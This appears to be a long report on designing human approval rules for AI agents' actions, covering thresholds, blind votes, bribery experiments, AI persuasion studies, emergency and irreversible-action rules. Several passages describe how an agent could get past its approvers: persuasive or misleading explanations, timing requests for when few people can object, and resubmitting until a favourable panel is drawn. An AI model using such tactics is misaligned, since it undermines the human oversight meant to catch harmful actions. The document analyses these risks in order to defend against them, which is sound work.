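Giving approvers different information to check is the most direct way to stop them from making the same mistake. For a change of bank details, one approver could phone the supplier on a number from the original contract, while the other compares the request with past invoices and payments. A forged email might fool either of them if it were all they had. If both read only the agent's explanation, it primes them much as a Sydney nurse primed her colleague by naming the drug before the colleague looked. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, which helps them understand a complicated action, but an approval application could withhold it until they have looked at the underlying records and noted a first view.

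Approvers can also vote blind, without seeing one another's answers until everyone has voted. The application has to send the request to all of them at once, because if the second person receives it only after the first has approved it, the second person can infer the first answer.

The evidence for blind votes is mixed. Cymek found no clear difference between blind and non-blind pairs in the number of targets detected, and one mammogram study she cites found that blind readings gave slightly better detection but also slightly more false alarms. The stronger reason to use blind votes comes from experiments in which people with several tasks depended on a reliable partner's results, since approvers usually have other work to do. Colleagues can still see each person's vote afterwards, which gives approvers a reason to take care and lets them discuss a split decision after each has formed a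 view.

Approvers with different expertise tend to miss different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) watched 86 pairs of hospital staff in Lausanne prepare morphine for a mannequin in a room with deliberate errors. Pairs of physicians noticed the patient's documented allergy more often than pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants did (75% vs. 47%), but they noticed less often that the drug had expired (46% vs. 69%). Both groups did the formal double-check poorly, and the median pair completed one of its seven steps.

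If two pairs checked the same dose independently, and either could stop it, the chances of catching each error would be:

| Pairs who check | Allergy caught | Expired drug caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two nursing pairs | 72% | 90% |
| Two physician pairs | 94% | 71% |
| One of each | 87% | 83% |

The mixed arrangement has the least serious weakness. It works only if the rule requires an approval from each group, because two physicians could approve the expired drug if any two approvals were enough. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 24 physician pairs.

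Organisations can protect approvers' attention by asking them less often. Anthropic describes running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands cannot reach anything important, so nobody has to approve each one. The drawback is that somebody has to configure the sandbox for every new capability. A classifier can also screen out routine commands, but approvers then depend on it to pass on the dangerous ones.

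Another option is to have people review the agent's plan before it starts, instead of reviewing each step separately. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see danger in it, but they at least seem to read it. Two approvers also learn far more about what could go wrong from a plan for moving a customer database than from forty separate requests to copy a table.

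For actions that do not justify two approvals every time, the optional checks in Sydney suggest letting a single approver ask for a second opinion. Asking must not hold up the rest of the queue, or approvers will learn not to ask.

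## Protecting a small group of approvers from pressure and capture

Careful approvers can still let a harmful action through if someone has bribed, threatened or persuaded them. They can also use their position to hold up an action that everyone else wants. The approval rule determines how many approvers it takes to let an action through or hold one up.

### How many people it takes to force or block an action

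Under a k-of-n rule, anyone who controls k approvers can force an action through. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1 approvers, which leaves only k − 1 to approve it. The table also gives the chance that a pool contains enough people who would go along with an outsider, assuming each approver independently has a 10% chance of doing so.

| Rule | People needed to force | People needed to block | Chance the pool has enough to force | Chance the pool has enough to block |
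|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The number of approvers needed to force an action and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, where n is the size of the pool. In a pool of five, raising the threshold therefore makes actions harder to force but easier to block. Only a larger pool makes both harder. To require f people to force an action and b people to block it, an organisation needs f + b − 1 approvers and a threshold of f.

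The 10% is unlikely to be the same for forcing an approval and blocking one, because someone who would never approve a fraud might agree to leave a request unanswered. If silence counts as refusal, the only record of this is an expired request.

An attacker may not need to control all k approvers, because honest ones make mistakes. In the bank-details example, a 4-of-5 rule passes 0.7% of harmful changes. That rises to 2.7% if one approver is corrupt, 10% if two are, and 36% if three are. An approver who refuses everything cuts the share of sound changes that pass from 92% to 66%, and a second stops them all. At the costs used earlier, one obstructive approver costs the company about £2.50 per request and one corrupt approver about £1, although a fraudster who had bribed an approver would presumably send more requests.

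### What an approver can ask for in return

Cameron and McCarty (2004) use the term *veto bargaining* for any situation in which one side makes a proposal that the other can only accept or reject. One of their examples is a subordinate who offers a superior an alternative to current policy. A team asking for approval to use an agent is in much the same position, so Cox and McCubbins's second trade-off applies here too.

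That trade-off is between policies that serve the general welfare and policies that benefit particular people, factions or regions. Haggard and McCubbins explain that the side payments veto holders demand can be local projects or tax loopholes, and that with many effective vetoes even a broad reform becomes a package of favours.

Suppose a ministry wants agents to merge its regional benefit records, which would save £200,000, and each veto holder asks for £30,000 for their own office. With three veto holders, the ministry still gains £110,000, but with seven, the favours cost £210,000 and the merger is no longer worth doing. The calculation applies only to people whose consent the ministry cannot replace.

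Other concessions seem harmless but weaken the checks themselves. A head of procurement might let an agent audit suppliers' invoices as long as it skips her department's. A sales director might approve a new fraud filter in return for a promise that it will never screen his largest customers.

Cox and McCubbins do not think side payments are always harmful. Agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of effective vetoes grows, and targeted spending may be the most efficient way to secure it. Some apparent favours also benefit everyone. A canal has to run through a particular district, but the whole country may gain from it. In the ministry, a regional head might refuse to approve the merger until someone pays to scan her paper files. If the agents could not handle her region's claims without the scans, the ministry should probably have budgeted for them anyway.

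An organisation can allow this kind of bargain by making approvers write their conditions into the request. The other approvers then vote on the condition as part of the action. The procurement head would have to ask her colleagues, in writing, to exempt her invoices from the audit.

### Bribing two officials instead of one

Anti-corruption guidelines often recommend the *four-eyes principle*, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in a bribery game. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money could do the briber a favour, which gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public. The official could also keep the money without doing the favour, which cost the public much less. In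 some sessions the public's losses fell on other participants, and in others they reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

In one version, two officials had to agree. If their first votes differed, each saw the other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the briber got no favour. Each official therefore had a veto, as under a 2-of-2 rule.

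The share of possible deals that ended in a favour rose from 25% with one official to 47% with two who each received the full bribe, and to 42% with two who split it. Adding a second official should have reduced corruption if the two had decided independently. Pairs rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did and tended to reward small ones less often, which gave bribers a reason to pay more.

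The vetoes did little to stop this. When the two officials initially disagreed about doing the favour, they ended up doing it in 73% of cases if each received the full bribe, and in 53% if they split it. In their messages, only 12% of statements mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for using favours or refusals to keep the bribes coming.

These results show that people can give up a veto within minutes if their partner explains how both could earn more. They do not show that corrupt officials win over honest ones, because both officials in a pair had already accepted the bribe by the time they voted on the favour. The one who voted against it may just have wanted to keep the money and save the 4 units. The game also had no police or employer who might catch them.

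*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested adding a second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree to pay. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The equivalent for AI approvals is requiring two people from the team that wants an action to sign the request before it reaches the approvers.

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the four-eyes principle reduced corruption by increasing uncertainty. The benefit disappeared when the briber used an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. Inside a company, a long-serving colleague who knows what each approver wants could act as such an intermediary.

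The differences may arise partly because Schikora's officials could talk to each other and Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested this explanation directly. A bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it, and in half of the design they could first chat for 30 seconds. Without the chat, each official accepted about half of the bribes offered, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual acceptance barely changed, at 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases, mainly because their decisions matched more often.

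This was a student's seminar paper, and its 177 participants played for snacks, so it carries less weight than the other experiments. The result is also less certain than 178 independent bribes would make it, because the same people played several rounds. Bribers offered fewer bribes when the officials could talk, which offset part of the effect.

Talking is probably not the whole explanation. Schikora's participants kept the same partners for ten rounds, so a favour could earn them another bribe in the next round. The second person's role also differed between the experiments. When two people must agree to pay a bribe, either one can stop it from being offered, whereas Schikora's officials were deciding what to do with money they had already accepted.

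Approvers who disagree often have good reason to talk, because one may have noticed something the other missed. But letting the first votes stand is safer for actions that an outsider would pay to get approved, such as a change of bank details. If new information comes up, the requester can add it and send the updated request to different approvers.

### An agent that argues its own case

An AI agent can reach all four approvers with one written explanation, whereas someone bribing them would have to bribe each one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive AI-written text can be. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human, without knowing which.

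The AI systems moved people's views about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation. That was 6 points more than world championship debaters managed, who had prepared and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap to about 4 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

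The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who had heard many inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

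In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers increased it by 7p.

Unlike these participants, approvers have the job of checking, and they can often look up the records easily. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy or giving away 21p. The researchers also told the AI to persuade them, while an agent explaining a refund may have no such instruction. But an attacker could give it one, and training that rewards agents for completing tasks might favour explanations that win approval. The experiments make it plausible that an agent could sway several approvers at once, but they do not show how often it would succeed.

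Even a modest effect on each approver could matter under a high threshold. Suppose an agent's explanation doubles the share of harmful bank-detail changes that each approver accepts, from 20% to 40%. A single approver would let through twice as many. A 4-of-5 rule would let through 8.7% instead of 0.7%, about thirteen times as many, even if the approvers still judged independently. If they also tended to make the same mistakes, more harmful changes would get through.

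An agent might be even more persuasive if it could write to each approver separately and tailor its messages, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring made only a small difference. Showing every approver the same text prevents this tailoring and has no downside, but it doesn't help if the text is misleading.

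Limiting the length of the explanation is worth trying, with each claim linked to the record that supports it. Hackenburg and colleagues both shortened and slowed the AI's replies, so a word limit alone might have less effect than they found. A limit would also remove useful detail from honest explanations. Approvers can take questions to the person responsible for the agent, which avoids the kind of long conversation that made the AI in the study so effective.

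The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. That is too late to protect a payment that leaves the account within the hour. For a standing permission, the fading is a reason to have approvers review the records again after a few months and decide whether they would still grant the permission.

### Rotation, random selection and recorded reasons

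Rotating approvers makes it harder for a briber to build up trust with any of them. Schikora names staff rotation as another common recommendation against corruption, and the fixed partners in his study are the situation it is meant to prevent. But Horten's participants changed partners every round, and pairs who could talk still accepted 41% of bribes, so rotation may not be enough by itself. Rotating the people who set the approval rules can also make compromise harder, because department heads compromise more easily when they expect to keep meeting. It makes more sense to rotate the people who approve individual actions and leave the rule-setters in place.

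Selecting approvers at random for each request gives stronger protection against both capture and obstruction. Suppose a company has 20 qualified approvers and randomly draws five for each request, four of whom must agree. Someone who controls four people in a fixed panel of five can force through any request. If those four are instead among the 20, they all end up on the same panel in only about one in 970 requests. An attacker would need to control 14 of the 20 to have a better than even chance of forcing a particular request through. Two people can block every request on a fixed panel of five, but only about 5% of requests if the company draws panels from 20.

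The company has to keep the names secret until the panel has voted. Otherwise, an attacker can wait for the draw and approach those five people. The company also has to prevent repeated draws. An attacker who controls ten of the 20 has a 15% chance of success on each draw but a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in five, and an agent can resubmit a request in seconds. Sending resubmitted requests back to the original panel removes this advantage, but it conflicts with the advice to show new information to fresh approvers. The company could instead allow only one new panel per request. It also needs 20 people who understand the action, which a small organisation may not have.

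Recorded reasons make it harder to trade an approval for an unrelated favour, because colleagues can check them later. None of these experiments tested recorded reasons. They are easy to fake if an approver can paste in the agent's explanation, so approvers should have to state which records they looked at and what those records showed. People who refuse should have to do the same, and anyone who lets a request expire should have to explain why, because otherwise the easiest way to obstruct a request is still to ignore it.

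A full record of votes and reasons also shows which approvers are lenient and which arguments work on them. The intermediaries in the experiment by Fan and colleagues had similar information. Auditors need to see the record, but the teams that submit requests and their agents do not.

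## Setting the rule for urgent actions

Drawing a random panel, keeping its members secret and recording their reasons all take time. When malicious software is spreading through a hospital's network, the approvers may have ten minutes, and some of them will be in meetings or asleep. Even then, it is often better to keep the threshold and change something else, such as the size of the pool, the deadline, the default, or when people give their approval.

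### Enlarging the pool before lowering the threshold

Suppose each approver has a 60% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them answer in that time is then 36% under a 2-of-2 rule, 91% under 2-of-5 and 34% under 4-of-5.

People who answer can still be wrong. If they accept 90% of sound actions and 20% of harmful ones, as in the bank-details example, each person approves a sound action in time with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a harmful one with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The table assumes the default is to refuse.

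| Rule | Enough people answer in ten minutes | Sound actions that pass | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 36% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 1-of-2 | 84% | 79% | 23% |
| 2-of-5 | 91% | 86% | 11% |
| 3-of-7 | 90% | 83% | 4% |
| 4-of-5 | 34% | 24% | 0.1% |

A hospital that finds its 2-of-2 rule too slow could require only one approval (1-of-2) or add three people to the pool (2-of-5). The 2-of-5 rule lets through more sound actions in time than 1-of-2, and half as many harmful ones. A 3-of-7 rule also lets through more sound actions than 1-of-2, but only 4% of harmful ones. With these larger pools, however, every alert interrupts five or seven people, all of whom need to understand hospital networks.

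To have enough approvers available 90% of the time, the hospital needs a pool of three people for a threshold of one, five for a threshold of two, seven for three and nine for four. At this level of availability, raising the threshold by one adds two people to the pool.

These figures overstate availability if all the approvers sleep at the same hours. Having approvers in different time zones helps, and so does paying people to be on call. Two people who each answer 95% of the time are both available 90% of the time, almost as often as at least two of five ordinary approvers are. If both must approve, only 3.6% of harmful actions pass, but a mistaken refusal by either person still blocks a sound action.

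### Deadlines and the meaning of silence

A longer deadline helps most where the threshold is high. Someone who misses the first ten minutes may have the same 60% chance of answering in the next ten. If so, waiting twenty minutes instead of ten raises the chance of enough answers from 34% to 82% under 4-of-5, but only from 91% to 99.7% under 2-of-5. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the software can infect in those extra ten minutes.

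When the deadline passes, the organisation has to choose between acting and not acting without the approvers' help. In the notation used for expected loss, going ahead is the better default if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

where p is the share of harmful requests, B the loss from a wrong refusal and H the loss from a wrong approval. Suppose 30% of an agent's requests to disconnect a ward are false alarms. An unnecessary disconnection costs £20,000, and staying connected during a real attack costs £50,000. Refusing on silence then loses £35,000 on average and disconnecting loses £6,000, so the ward should disconnect. For the change of bank details, refusing loses £9.50 and going ahead loses £50, so silence should mean no.

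Treating silence as consent can stop more harmful actions than requiring approvals. Suppose that, with the same approvers, an action goes ahead after ten minutes unless any one of five people objects. Each person has a 48% chance of answering and objecting to a harmful action, so only 3.8% of harmful actions get past all five, compared with 11% under the 2-of-5 approval rule. But this rule also blocks more sound actions, because a single mistaken objection stops them, so only 73% pass.

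The two rules differ most when alerts fail. If an attacker disables the paging system, every harmful action passes under the objection rule and none passes under the approval rule. If the paging system fails 10% of the time, the objection rule goes from passing fewer harmful actions than the approval rule to passing more (13% versus 10%). An agent that chooses when to submit its requests could also pick an hour when few people are available to object. Silence should therefore count as consent only if the system can confirm that the alert reached people.

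The default can also be a smaller action. If no approver answers, the agent could isolate only the infected machine and leave the rest of the ward connected until one does.

Another option when an approver doesn't respond is to escalate the request. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo in September 2026 to speed up the approval of equipment that stops hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, if an office has not answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office, and the lack of an answer does not count as approval. Each approval step also gets a responsible owner and a deadline. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version followed in November.

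The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memo that requires approvers to count delay as an operational risk and to document their reasons for any refusal. However, an approver who must explain refusals but not approvals has a reason to approve doubtful requests. Requiring reasons for approvals as well avoids that bias.

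Military planners have also considered letting AI act without prior approval in fast combat, unless a human objects. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised US doctrine on choosing targets. The doctrine envisages future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, whereas a human currently starts it. The approval threshold for starting an action in such a system is zero, so protection depends entirely on the monitor noticing a mistake and stopping it in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

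### When a deadline produces a better decision

A deadline limits how long people wait, and under some conditions it also improves their decision. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models a project that needs the consent of two factions. Both would pay for it, but only one would benefit, and neither knows which. News may reveal this at any time, and the faction that would not benefit then blocks the project permanently.

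Suppose two departments must agree to let an agent take over a shared scheduling system. The change will cost each department £40,000 and save one of them £100,000, and each is equally likely to get the saving. If the first department will get it, a pilot study may show this at any time, but if the second will, the study will show nothing. Each week without news therefore makes the first department less hopeful and the second more hopeful.

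The first department supports the change until its chance of winning falls to 40%, where it would only break even. The second department gains by waiting until just before that point. There is a one-in-six chance that the study names the first department as the winner before then, in which case the second blocks the change.

| | Change approved | First department's expected gain | Second department's expected gain | Combined gain |
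|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 83% | £0 | £16,700 | £16,700 |
| Both must decide today | 100% | £10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |

Without a deadline, a cheaper change can be less likely to be approved. At a cost of £30,000 per department, the first department stays in favour for longer, so the second waits longer and the chance of approval drops to 71%.

Ginzburg proves that in this setting a compulsory minimum delay never raises the members' total welfare. A deadline does raise it, unless either the factions would approve the project at once anyway, or the project is expensive and the faction that becomes pessimistic is small. The example leaves out the harm done by delay itself, and including it would strengthen the case for a deadline.

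The result depends on news that turns one side into an opponent. It could apply to a release or a shared system, where the approvers' departments have different interests. The hospital's approvers, however, all want to know whether the attack is real, and news helps them choose correctly. Ginzburg points out that committees whose members agree on the right choice in each situation would always want more information if getting it had no downside. A deadline helps them only because waiting does harm. The model also leaves out harm to people without a vote, which a mandatory delay might reveal.

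### Ending a vote once the answer is clear

A vote can close before its deadline, most simply when no remaining vote can change the result. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two refusals are enough to reject a request, so the application can close it without waiting for the other three people.

Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, work out when to stop earlier than that and accept a small risk of error. In their model, a planner wants to carry out whatever most of a group prefers. Votes arrive at random times before a fixed deadline, and each period of waiting does some harm. The planner stops once the lead (the difference between yes and no votes) reaches a threshold that depends on turnout and the time left.

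Turnout matters because a given lead becomes more or less convincing as votes come in. The model starts by treating every possible number of supporters as equally likely. In a group of seven, the chance that the side in front has the support of the majority is then:

| Lead | Few votes in | More votes in | Nearly all or all votes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% (1–0) | 76% (2–1) | 79% (3–2), 100% (4–3) |
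| 2 | 93% (2–0) | 93% (3–1) | 100% (4–2) |
| 3 | 99% (3–0) | 100% (4–1) | |

A one-vote lead is least convincing midway through voting, when the votes cast show that the group is divided and enough votes are missing to reverse the result. In large groups, the lead needed to stop voting early therefore rises with turnout at first, then falls once few voters remain. The same reasoning supports a quorum, the minimum turnout before a vote counts, because a very early lead is too little evidence about the people who have not voted.

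The required lead normally falls steadily and reaches zero at the deadline, because no more information can arrive after that. It can rise for a while, however, if most of the remaining votes will come late. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with seven voters and three dates. If the vote is 3–1, the planner should stop on the first date but wait on the second, because the three missing votes will probably all arrive on the third. Similarly, an approver on the night shift might act on a 3–1 vote at 3:00 a.m. but wait at 8:50 a.m., when the day shift is about to log in.

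Bhatt and colleagues tested an approximate version of the rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on spending and software changes in referendums. Polkadot's current system can approve a proposal before the end of a 28-day voting period but cannot reject one early. They set the rule's parameters using the earlier half of their data and replayed 466 later referendums vote by vote.

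| Error tolerance | Decisions that differed from the majority at the deadline | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

With a 2% tolerance, the rule settled the median referendum on about day 11, after roughly 60% of its eventual voters had voted. This cut the usual decision time by about half. Most of the speed gain came from accepting the first one or two errors in a hundred. The comparison assumes that people would have voted at the same times under the new rule. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a minority might hold back its votes until the required lead had shrunk, then close the vote in its favour. Two of the three researchers work for Parity Technologies, which develops Polkadot's software.

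In this test, an "error" is a decision that differs from what most accounts wanted. Such a decision may be harmless, and may even match Polkadot's official result, which weights votes by tokens and disagrees with the majority of accounts in about 17% of cases. When people approve AI actions, preventing harm usually matters more than accurately reflecting the majority's opinion. If any lead is enough at the deadline, a change of bank details would go through with one approval and no response from the other four approvers. An organisation that adopts a falling threshold should therefore set a floor of, say, two approvals, below which the request fails, and should expect attackers to wait until the threshold drops to that floor.

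The blockchain network Arbitrum discourages late voting in elections to its Security Council. Bhatt and colleagues note that votes cast late in the election period carry less and less weight, reaching zero at the deadline. This would be hard to copy in an approval application, where most late voters are people who were asleep when the request arrived.

### Acting now and ratifying later

One person can start an urgent action if a larger group has to confirm it soon afterwards. The hospital might let any one of five approvers disconnect a ward for an hour, and require three of the five to agree to extend it. If each approver has an independent 60% chance of answering in any ten-minute period, there is a 99% chance that at least one answers in the first ten minutes, and three will almost certainly answer within the hour.

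This arrangement limits the harm of a wrong approval to what the action can do before the larger group decides. If an unnecessary disconnection costs £2,000 an hour and the group reverses it after an hour, the mistake costs the hospital about £2,000. But if the agent has wiped a server, the other approvers can't undo that by disapproving. Ratification therefore protects an organisation to the extent that it can undo the action.

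The default matters here too, because it determines how long one person's decision lasts. That person can disconnect a ward for only an hour if three people must agree to extend the disconnection, but indefinitely if three people must agree to cancel it. In the second case, the disconnection may stay in place just because two colleagues are absent and a third dislikes conflict. Ending it automatically can also be dangerous, since reconnecting a ward in the middle of an attack would spread the infection. The hospital could instead require a second person's approval to extend the disconnection for another hour, and call in a senior manager if nobody answers.

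Ratifying an action afterward is also a different choice from approving it beforehand. After an hour, the ward has switched to paper records and switching back takes work, so three people who would have refused a disconnection beforehand may now find it easier to leave it in place. To counter this, the application can ask each of them two separate questions: whether the first person should have acted, and whether the action should continue.

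The counter-drone memo similarly has approvers give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, with the longer paperwork to follow. This works if somebody completes the paperwork before the interim approval runs out. If approvers routinely renew the interim approval instead, the interim standard becomes permanent in practice.

### Approving a class of actions in advance

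An organisation can also hold the vote before an emergency. The hospital's approvers could decide that an agent may isolate any single computer that shows signs of encrypting files without permission, for up to 30 minutes, with no more than five computers isolated at once. Because this decision isn't urgent, they can use the high threshold that would be too slow during an attack. The agent then needs no further approvals to start isolating computers within those limits when an attack comes.

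US policy on autonomous weapons contains an exemption of this kind. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) exempts some defensive systems that intercept attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. To qualify, a system must have an operator supervising it, target objects and not people, and defend a base, vessel or vehicle of a specified kind. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, such systems have existed for decades and existing reviews are enough to keep them safe.

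Advance approval depends on an accurate description of the situation, which can change. If the hospital later connects infusion pumps to the same network, an approval for "any single computer" will also cover a device that is keeping a dose steady. To deal with this problem, the directive requires a new senior review when an approved weapon's software, mission, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. The counter-drone memo is more permissive but also ties new reviews to changed circumstances. One service must reuse another's earlier approvals and test results where the circumstances match, and may repeat a safety review only if a material change creates a new risk.

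### Three emergency rules

The directive's senior review is a 3-of-3 rule, applied twice. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023), which lets one person do what otherwise takes three. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that some requirements, such as testing, still apply before officials can grant the waiver.

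The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, and called for yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or restricts commanders' judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was still no report of a new version, so the 2023 rules appear to remain in force.

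American nuclear command is faster still, because an incoming missile may leave only minutes to respond. The president alone can order a launch, which is a 1-of-1 rule, but carrying out the order takes at least two officers. They check that the order is genuine and do not vote on whether it is wise, so the second officer guards against a forged order or a rogue colleague but not against a president's mistake.

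A hospital could divide the work the same way. One director on call decides whether to disconnect, and two engineers confirm that the instruction came from her and names the right ward. Their check adds perhaps a minute and protects against a caller who imitates her voice.

Arbitrum's emergency rule removes the usual delay but still requires broad agreement. Changes to the network normally go through a vote of token holders and waiting periods that last weeks. Under Arbitrum's 2023 constitution, nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can act at once in a security emergency, but they must then publicly explain what they did and why. An attacker would have to win over or fool nine people. But such a high threshold requires members who respond quickly. If each member answers in time with probability 0.6, at least nine of the twelve are available only 23% of the time. At 0.9, the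 figure is 97%.

Arbitrum's method suits an organisation whose ordinary process is slowed by waiting periods. It would do little for a hospital whose delay comes from finding approvers. The Pentagon's waiver is the easiest of the three to use and depends most on one official's judgement, though it applies to acquiring a weapon, not firing it.

### Who decides that an action is urgent

The main objection to emergency rules is that whoever can declare an emergency controls the threshold. If urgent requests need only one approval and one manager can call a request urgent, anyone with that manager's support can bypass a 4-of-5 rule.

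Overusing the urgent label lets through many more harmful requests, even when staff use it honestly. In the bank-details example, a 4-of-5 rule passes 0.7% of harmful requests and a 1-of-5 rule passes 67%. If staff label one request in twenty urgent and send it through the 1-of-5 rule, about 4% of harmful requests pass, roughly six times as many as under the 4-of-5 rule alone. This assumes harmful requests are no more likely than others to be labelled urgent. A fraudster would label all of them urgent, and 67% would pass.

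Human Rights Watch (2023) makes this objection to the Pentagon's waiver, which it calls a loophole. It is hard to judge from the public record how serious the loophole is. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Outsiders cannot tell whether no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or the department had waived the review for those that did.

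Whoever decides an action's category has the same power. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. An official who can classify a weapon as semi-autonomous doesn't need a waiver, because the senior review never applies. The directive at least calls for a written record of any decision that a system is exempt.

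Emergency rules should stay, but misusing an emergency declaration should be harder than meeting the ordinary approval rule. If a hospital has no quick way to disconnect a ward, someone will eventually pull out a cable or borrow a colleague's password, leaving no useful record in the log.

One way to decide whether an action is urgent is to use a measurable trigger instead of judgement, such as malicious software on three or more machines. People can check afterwards whether the trigger was met, although an attacker might fake it. The agent should not be the only source of the evidence, for the same reason that AWS advises against letting a language model alone sort requests by risk. Where judgement is unavoidable, the person who declares the emergency should not be the one who asked for the action, and neither person's approval should count towards the emergency threshold. Abusing a 1-of-5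 emergency rule then takes three people: one to ask, one to declare and one to approve.

The organisation can also limit which actions an emergency declaration allows. A security emergency might allow the hospital to disconnect wards but not to change suppliers' bank details, so a fraudster would gain nothing by starting one. The organisation can also make emergencies harder to prolong by requiring one approval for the first hour, three of five for the next day and four of five for anything longer. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a similar rule for states of emergency, in which each renewal would need a larger majority in the legislature.

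Reviewing emergency declarations afterwards takes little effort and deters casual use, provided the reviewers do not report to the people who made the declarations. Reviewers can start by counting how often each team declares an emergency. If a team does so in one request out of fifty in January and one out of five by June, either its work has become far more dangerous or its ordinary rule is too slow. If the rule is too slow, enlarging the ordinary pool of approvers would remove much of the reason to declare emergencies.

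## Setting the rule for actions that cannot be undone

Emergency rules provide less protection because waiting does harm. But many irreversible actions, such as publishing a model's weights or deleting old records, can wait. Delay gives people time to find out whether the action is harmful while they can still decide against it. An organisation may therefore need to require more approvals than the expected harm alone would suggest.

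### What a day's wait is worth

Suppose an agent proposes an action that gains a company 10 units if it is sound but has a 10% chance of being harmful. Waiting a day loses the company 2 units and reveals whether the action is sound. The company can act now, or wait and act only if the action is sound.

If the harm is irreversible and causes a loss of 200, acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 on average, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = +7. If the company can undo the action for a net loss of 15, acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = +7.5, slightly more than waiting.

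| | Harm costs 15 | Harm costs 60 | Harm costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | **+7.5** | +3 | −11 |
| Wait a day, then act if sound | +7 | **+7** | **+7** |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approvers are most likely to make a mistake in the case shown in the middle column. The expected gain is 9 and the expected harm is 6, so approvers who compare the two will say yes, although waiting is worth 4 more than approving. In this example, waiting is the better choice whenever the harm, if it happened, would be greater than 20.

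Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. Loggers can cut down a preserved forest later, but nobody can restore it once it is gone. As Sunstein (2008) explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Arrow and Fisher concluded that it is worth paying something to wait for missing information. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. According to Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, the two works showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards the irreversible choice if it leaves out the value of later information, even for people who don't mind taking risks.

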